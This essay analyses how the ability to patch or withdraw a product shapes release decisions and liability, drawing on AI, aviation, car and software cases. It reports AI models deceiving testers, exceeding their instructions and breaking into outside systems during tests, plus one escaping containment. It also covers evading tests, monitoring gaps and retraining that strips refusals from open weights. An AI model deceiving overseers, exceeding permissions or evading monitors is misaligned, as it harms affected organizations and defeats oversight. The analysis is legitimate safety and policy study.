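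The clause also makes a company's standards depend on its least careful competitor. If one lab releases a dangerous system, every lab with such a clause has permission to relax its rules, including those whose customers would have tolerated a delay. A lab can have this permission without using it, however. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, it considered the framework out of date and was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

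### The model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The journalist Jasper Jackson adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

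This is evidence that competition and easy patching don't always lead to an early release. OpenAI could have launched the model, added instructions and filters, and kept training it while people used it. Instead it gave up a launch while competing closely with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had found a problem with the model's behavior in testing and treated that as a reason to stop, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

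OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that autumn. One of its unreleased models had got into outside computer systems during a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, gives early evidence that a forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is more worrying when it can also break into computers, and when it can take irreversible actions for its users.

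Giving up the launch also delayed customers' next model by only a few weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Missing a release matters less when another is coming soon, as with Chrome's frequent releases. A company that released a new model once every two years would have found it much harder to give one up.

OpenAI has since made its requirements stricter. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. In November it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The company has an interest in appearing responsible, but the shelved launch suggests that it has accepted at least some delay.

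The decision still depended on the tests finding the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly enough under testing for OpenAI to notice. A model that was equally deceptive but better at recognizing tests might have passed, leaving the company to discover the deception after release.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's leaders could have decided differently, and people outside the company might never have learned of the test results. A rival with similar results might release its model. OpenAI says that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said that its own pause in training and testing set it back against competitors, and it has asked other labs to agree on common limits.

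## AI releases that cannot be taken back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in a day because every copy of the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this ability. Even if a developer keeps the weights private, withdrawing the model does little about security flaws that attackers have already used it to find, or damage it has already done to other people's computers.

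### Why nobody can recall published weights

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. The developer can take the files off its website and publish better ones, but it has no connection to the copies other people have, so it can't update or delete them remotely, and it gets no automatic reports when they cause trouble. A carmaker can at least write to the registered owners of a faulty car, but nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model.

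Each user of an open model decides whether to switch to a corrected version. People usually want a browser that doesn't crash, but someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Getting 99% of users to switch would be an excellent result for a browser patch, but with an open model, the remaining 1% might include everyone the fix was meant to stop. Many people also retrain open models for their own purposes, and they would have to repeat that work to switch.

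Built-in safeguards may not last either. A hosted model's filters and system prompt run on the developer's computers, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights can leave them out. The model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but more training can undo that. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* with gpt-oss, an open model from their employer, OpenAI. After they trained it further by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, it refused almost none of them and could still answer difficult science questions about as well as before.

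### How OpenAI tested its open model

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On July 11, Sam Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. His reason was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, similarly said that it "can't be deprecated", or retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model on August 5 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

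Before publishing an open model, developers had usually measured how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this tested the wrong model, because a determined attacker would retrain it before using it. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

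For biology, they removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to search the web and gave it extra practice on relevant problems. They compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its High level of danger, and with three Chinese open models. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on one by a single point and scored lower on the other three. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, one of the Chinese models.

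The extra training in hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly. Without hints from the researchers, it failed every attempt to break into a set of simulated networks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers inferred that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do.

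This was a sensible way to test a model that nobody could recall, because it measured what an attacker could do with the weights. But the result applies to the methods of 2025, and training methods and the tools people connect to a model improve while the weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tools were simple and their training data limited. The developer of a hosted model can test it again a year later and withdraw it if the result has changed. Downloaded copies of gpt-oss can't be withdrawn, so the original result has to hold for as long as anyone keeps one.

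Comparing each new model with existing ones has another weakness, which the researchers also point out. Suppose every open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it. No single release looks important, but after 10 releases the best open model is 63% more capable than at the start. A developer therefore also has to ask how dangerous the model is in itself.

As a safeguard, before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology collections. Retraining can remove a refusal more easily than it can add knowledge the model never had. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction, so this precaution seems to have achieved little here.

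OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is some of the most direct evidence that a company takes more care when it can't fix a product later. In April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Three months later it postponed gpt-oss, although Chinese companies already offered capable open models. Its chief executive said the delay was because the release would be permanent. The comparison is imperfect, since gpt-oss was an unfamiliar kind of product for OpenAI, and the company had promised to test more carefully after the GPT-4o episode. Still, the difference in treatment is what we would expect from the economic argument.

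### The case for open weights

Permanence also has advantages. The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o could have kept using it if OpenAI had released the weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, including the patterns behind faults such as flattery, which they can't see through a chat window.

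People who download a model's weights can also repair the model. If the developer goes out of business or doesn't consider a behavior a fault, someone else can retrain the model and share the result, whereas users of a hosted model have to wait for the developer to fix it.

Open models can help defenders too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't need a vendor's permission to use it in an emergency, and no vendor's filter can wrongly block its questions as an attacker's.

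People who run a released model choose whether to install a repair. This works well when a fault, such as a wrong answer, mainly hurts the person running the model, but badly when it endangers someone else, because the person running the model may want the fault. The access that lets researchers repair a model also lets attackers remove its safeguards. The case for publishing is therefore strong for models without dangerous abilities and weakens as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High capability level, and called for ways to make weights hard to retrain for particular tasks.

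### Giving defenders a head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The first partners, about 50, included Apple, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business.

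Anthropic could instead have released the model, watched for misuse and withdrawn it if necessary. But an attacker who had used it for one afternoon to find a software flaw and build an exploit (a working method of attack) would still have had the exploit after the withdrawal. The exploit would have worked until the vendor of the flawed software wrote a patch and users installed it, and Anthropic could not have done either for them.

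By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, reports that the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching them. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

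The length of a head start matters a great deal. Suppose that defenders need 60 days to find a flaw and write the patch, and that half of the remaining systems then install it every 43 days, in line with Verizon's latest median. For a head start longer than 60 days,

share still exposed = 0.5^((head start in days − 60)/43)

| Head start | Systems still exposed when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| 63 days | 95% |
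| 6 months | 14% |
| 12 months | Under 1% |

These figures are optimistic because some systems never get the patch. Even so, they show that most of the protection comes late, because patches are released in the early weeks but few computers have installed them by then.

The 63 days run from the April announcement to June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start didn't end completely that day, because attackers still had to get past these safeguards.

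A week earlier, Anthropic had written that a safe general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards, or it may have decided not to wait because it expected rivals to catch up soon, which made waiting less useful and more of a competitive disadvantage.

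Anthropic ran the new models on computers it controlled, so it could still shut off access to them. According to Anthropic, the US government later used its export control powers to order access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut off. Nobody could have carried out such an order if the weights had been public.

### How much Mythos added

Restricting Mythos made sense only if it gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early alarm looked exaggerated to some people in cybersecurity. But a quiet month is weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, since few people had access to the model and a successful restriction would have had the same result.

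Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

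The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found improved capabilities, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalog was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in cURL, which its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools.

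So the restriction probably denied attackers a real advantage in building exploits and a smaller one in finding flaws. How long that could last depended mostly on other companies. A developer on Epoch's trend would match Mythos after about seven months, and OpenAI would do so after about four if it stayed three months ahead of the trend. If defenders can use the extra months, Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were improving so quickly that what Anthropic did hardly mattered. But no single company can make the delay last.

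### Agents that reached other people's systems

An AI model can also start causing harm before anyone outside the company can use it. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as running programs or browsing websites. Developers have to give it these tools during training and testing to find out what it can do.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked the records of more than 141,000 of its own security tests. It found that three of its models had reached the systems of three real organizations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). One of the models was an internal research model. Two of the organizations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a live database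 and another scanned about 9,000 targets. Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that the third uploaded malicious software, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen sensitive information.

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Bernard Condon (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*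 that the incidents did not appear to expose anything secret. In October Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An exposure window normally starts when a product goes on sale, but several of these events involved models still in development. Holding back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't prevent harm that occurs during development. Longer testing, the usual remedy for releasing too early, can add to that harm, because some of the agents reached outside systems during tests of how dangerous they were.

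### What an emergency stop can undo

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. In November OpenAI said that it now trains these models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

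A stop prevents the agent's next action. It can't reverse the earlier ones, as the 2026 incidents show:

| What an agent had done | What stopping it prevents | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a live database | Further access | Anything it had copied or changed |
| Uploaded malicious software | More uploads | The software on 15 systems |
| Scanned about 9,000 targets | More scans | Alarms for strangers to investigate |
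| Posted government information elsewhere | More posts | Copies of the post |
| Submitted real forms | More forms | Whatever the recipients did in response |

Software that an agent has left on another organization's computer keeps running after the agent stops. Only the owner can remove it, and only if they know it is there.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. Staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour and 7 more in the 35 seconds after the order. An automatic stop would remove most of the hour's delay, but only for behavior that the monitor recognizes.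 Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records, so a faster stop would not have helped.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the agent has done. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a large expense for a firm facing competition. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools.

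The pause gave OpenAI 11 days to add safeguards while its most capable models were idle. It was not meant as an emergency stop, and it did not help organizations that OpenAI's agents had already affected. Condon says OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

### Precautions that only work in advance

When a fix can't reach the harm, a developer has to rely on what it does beforehand. The value of waiting is roughly

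benefit of waiting = chance of a hidden danger × chance of finding it by waiting × harm that this would prevent

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, and six more months of testing would reveal it half the time. The delay costs $30 million in lost benefits. If the developer publishes the weights and can never withdraw them, the ability, if it exists, will do $2 billion of harm. The expected benefit of waiting is then 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $50 million, so waiting is worthwhile. If the developer hosts the model and can stop the harm after the first $100 million, the expected benefit is only $2.5 million, and releasing now is better. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so a safety test that is long enough for a hosted model may be far too short for an open one.

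A developer can also host a model for some months before it publishes the weights. People then get most of the benefit early, and the developer learns from real use while it can still decide not to publish. This works less well for abilities that help attackers, because attackers can use the hosted model too.

Limiting access to a model is less of a sacrifice than keeping it from everyone, but it leaves people out. Large companies with security teams are easier to approve than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Admitting more people also increases the chance of misuse. If each organization had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. At that scale, a failure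 would be almost certain, and the developer would have to depend on safeguards in the model or on patches that users had already installed.

Developers have to take precautions before they test an agent. Disconnecting the model from the internet protects people outside the test, but it also makes the test less like real use. A model that detects the difference may behave better than it would with live access, so developers can't be as confident in the result.

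## Who pays for the harm done before the fix

A developer has to pay for precautions in advance, and its incentive to do so depends on what share of the harm it would otherwise pay for. In the earlier example, the carmaker paid for a quarter, and a cheap patch was enough to make it ship too early. That share was an assumption, and real shares vary widely. Boeing's two crashes cost it about four times the value that US regulators would place on the lives lost. CrowdStrike argues that it owes Delta Air Lines less than 2% of what the airline claims to have lost.

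### What the MAX crashes cost Boeing

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The charge concerned deceiving the officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed, not selling a dangerous aircraft. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. The two sides then made a new agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), and the department dropped the charge. The table combines the terms of both agreements, with the 2021 terms taken from AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021).

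| Where the money goes | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines that bought the MAX | $1.77 billion | – |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Boeing's own compliance and safety programs | – | At least $455 million |

About 70% of the 2021 settlement went to Boeing's airline customers. Boeing took a new charge of only $743.6 million for that settlement, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. This equals the penalty plus the families' fund, so Boeing had probably already set aside the airlines' share. About 40% of the 2025 settlement is for improvements at Boeing, some of which it might have made anyway. The penalties in the two settlements together reach the legal maximum.

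The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, wrote that the 2025 agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but concluded that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court refused a rehearing in May (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*).

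The two family funds come to about $2.7 million for each of the 346 people who died. Families could accept this money and still sue. Boeing has settled most of the lawsuits confidentially, so the total it paid is not public. It accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, so juries had to decide only the amount. One jury awarded $49.5 million, and an earlier one awarded $28.45 million (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old*). A third awarded $29 million in August (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*). The three awards average about $36 million, nearly three times the $13 million per life used in the worked example.

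Valued at $13 million each, the 346 deaths are a loss of about $4.5 billion. In January 2020, with the MAX still out of service, Boeing's own figures for the cost of the grounding came to about $18 billion, including the cost of restarting production and concessions to airlines (Fortune, 2020). On these figures, Boeing escaped very little of the cost.

But that loss could influence the design of MCAS only if Boeing's managers expected it. Simulator training would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on its Southwest contract alone. For an $18 billion loss to outweigh that,

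chance of disaster > $200m ÷ $18,000m = about 1.1%

A manager who believed MCAS was nearly harmless would have put the chance far below 1%. Repeating the analysis of how MCAS might fail could have changed that manager's mind, but larger penalties would have done little to change it.

### The Autopilot verdict

In April 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which puts the total loss at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Tesla had turned down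 a $60 million settlement, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports the appeal, lists the case as pending.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict against Tesla will make products less safe, because a company that becomes liable for leaving out other safety features when it adds one may decide to add none. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the Chamber contends that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla for leaving out a limit on where Autopilot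 works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard at the time, and that the extra braking could have made cars stop unnecessarily.

This is a serious argument, but NHTSA's finding that Tesla was an "industry outlier" in its weak checks on drivers counts against it. The Chamber also relies on a Florida law under which courts judge a product by the technical knowledge available when the company made it. That is fair to a company that cannot change a car after selling it. Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked in every car already sold with a software update, although adding a missing camera would have required new hardware.

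The usual economic case for punitive damages is that some victims never sue and others lose. To make a firm bear the full cost of the harm it causes, a court would have to set

damages = harm caused by the firm ÷ chance that the firm pays

If Tesla caused $42.6 million of harm, a total of $242.6 million in damages is right when Tesla pays in about one comparable case in six. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be right if Tesla paid in one case in four. Nobody knows how often Tesla pays in comparable cases, so both sides are partly guessing.

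The wait also weakens the deterrent. More than seven and a half years have passed since the crash. For a company that can earn 8% a year on its money, a payment delayed that long costs about 56% as much as an immediate one, before any interest a court adds.

### Contracts that limit what a vendor owes

A business that buys software usually signs a contract limiting what the vendor will pay if the software fails, whereas a pedestrian has no contract with a carmaker. Delta canceled 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million people. ASIS International reports that Delta sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million, accusing it of forcing "untested and faulty updates" on customers. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

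Courts often refuse to apply a contract's limit on damages in cases of gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, which is unfavorable to Delta, says the ruling suggests that the contract will still cap any damages.

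These limits make sense because an airline knows much better than its security vendor what a day without computers would cost, and can keep backups or buy insurance. A vendor that had to cover every airline's losses would have to charge all its customers more, including a dentist with three computers. But the limits also give the vendor less reason to test its updates, and insurance probably covered only a small part of the losses from CrowdStrike's faulty file.

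Passengers are one step further from the vendor. Some have sued Delta, and in January 2026 a judge let them pursue several previously dismissed claims, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). If they win, Delta will pay, and the limit in its contract with CrowdStrike may stop it from recovering the money.

CrowdStrike's investors fared no better than its customers have so far. They sued, alleging that its leaders had put speed and profit first. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit because the investors had not shown that executives meant to mislead them or were severely reckless about whether their statements were true. Investors can sue over misleading statements, but not over poor testing alone.

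### Deaths of chatbot users

Families have also sued AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

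The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, four of them over suicides.

It is harder to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide than that software caused a plane crash. Investigators can show what Boeing's MCAS software did to an aircraft, but a suicide usually has several causes, and a court has to decide how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o also did not settle who should pay for any harm from advice the model had already given.

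Bankruptcy limits how much a firm can lose. Imagine a company with $50 million in assets is considering a release that has a 10% chance of doing harm. If the harm would be $30 million, the company's expected cost is $3 million. If the harm would be $3 billion, the company can still lose only its $50 million, so its expected cost is $5 million. Its financial incentive to be careful grows by only two thirds, even though the expected harm is 100 times greater. Liability is therefore weakest for small companies whose products could do enormous damage. The largest AI companies can pay for far more, but a bad enough disaster could exceed their assets too.

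### When a repair can be used against a firm

When a company patches a dangerous fault after someone is injured, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using the patch to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Daily Journal applies this reasoning to Tesla's Autopilot recall, arguing that it was not an admission of responsibility for an earlier crash.

The rule has two justifications. First, a repair is weak evidence of fault, since a careful company may improve a product after an accident that it was not to blame for. Second, and more important, people might put off repairs if each one could help a plaintiff in court. The rule has exceptions, for instance when a company claims that a safer design was impossible.

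The rule also protects a company only against people who were hurt before the repair. Tesla released its emergency-light update in late September 2021. Someone injured that August couldn't use the update to prove a defect. But if someone was injured in October, in a car that hadn't yet received the update, the rule wouldn't stop them from using it to show what Tesla knew. A company that patches every few weeks therefore keeps creating records that may help later plaintiffs.

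California does not apply its version of the rule when a plaintiff claims that a product was defective and does not have to prove that the maker was careless. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a fault in place just to avoid creating evidence of a repair, because new injuries would bring many more lawsuits. This reasoning is persuasive for a fault that keeps visibly hurting people, but less so for a rare one that the company hopes nobody will trace.

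### New rules in Europe and China

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that firms put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive applies to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or the vendor's computers, but it exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Victims have to show that a defect caused them damage, but not that the firm was careless.

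A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So a firm that can patch a product remains responsible for it after the sale, unlike a carmaker judged only by what was known in 2019. Releasing a better version later does not by itself make the old one defective, which gives firms some of the same protection as the US evidence rule.

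The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A firm can't use a contract to exclude this liability. But the directive doesn't cover a business's lost revenue, so it would not have helped an airline in Delta's position.

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act deals with the time between finding a security flaw and fixing it. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The act doesn't cover cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, or many services that run entirely online.

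In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on remote updates to cars. Carmakers must file an update with the authorities before sending it out, and must not release software they have not tested enough. They also can't use an update to hide a defect, and must treat an update that fixes one as a recall. Updates that add or change automated driving need the industry ministry's approval.

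The Chinese approach makes patching more expensive, while the European directive makes firms pay more for the harm their products cause. Filing and approval requirements give a carmaker more reason to finish its software before the sale. But if officials are slow to approve a repair, cars with a dangerous fault could stay on the road longer. The European approach avoids that delay but depends on victims who can afford to sue and a firm that can afford to pay.

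### Whether the threat of payment is enough

Firms respond to lost sales and embarrassment, often much faster than courts do. CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files in stages after the outage, before any ruling in Delta's case. Boeing's losses from the grounding were far larger than its penalties. These examples support the view that a firm with customers to lose already has a strong reason to be careful.

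In both cases, though, the harm was sudden and public, and it was clear whose product had caused it. Drivers sued Tesla one crash at a time, and the company could blame each driver. Most of Equifax's victims had never chosen to use it. In 2019 the company settled with US regulators for at least $575 million, or about $4 for each person whose records the attackers took, although actual losses varied greatly and many people probably lost nothing.

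Market pressure is also better at getting faults fixed than at preventing early releases. Customers punish a company for failures they have seen, and by then some people have already been hurt. A firm that expects to patch quickly can reasonably hope that most of its faults will never attract enough attention for customers to punish it. The argument that markets are enough therefore works best for frequent faults that customers notice, and poorly for rare ones that mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

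### Penalties that encourage silence

Making firms pay more can also give them a reason to hide a fault. In an invented example, a carmaker has discovered a fault that it can patch for $2 million. Admitting it would bring $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the company says nothing, there is a 30% chance that regulators will find out, and it will then pay the same $102 million plus a $115 million penalty for late reporting. The expected costs are

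admitting the fault = $102m

hiding it = 0.3 × ($102m + $115m) = about $65m

So the company hides it. Suppose that courts then double the damages and lost sales also double, so that the $100 million becomes $200 million. Hiding the fault now saves about $107 million instead of $37 million. (This leaves out the people who would be hurt in the meantime, whose claims would make hiding more expensive.)

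In the original example, admitting the fault becomes cheaper than concealing it if the chance of discovery rises above 47% or the penalty for late reporting exceeds $238 million. Regulators can therefore encourage honesty by punishing concealment more heavily than the fault itself and by collecting the information that would expose it. Under the TREAD Act of 2000, US carmakers must send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints, in addition to reporting defects within five working days. The act also made it a serious crime to mislead the agency about a defect that kills or badly injures someone, but it exempts people who did not know their violation would lead to such harm and who correct their reports within a reasonable time.

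A cheap patch can also make a firm more willing to admit a defect. A carmaker that faced a $300 million workshop recall had a strong reason to deny that a defect existed, and remote repair removes most of that expense. Firms still fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but they respond differently. CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its mistakes in August 2024 while Delta was threatening to sue, whereas Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers about the Autopilot remedy secret.
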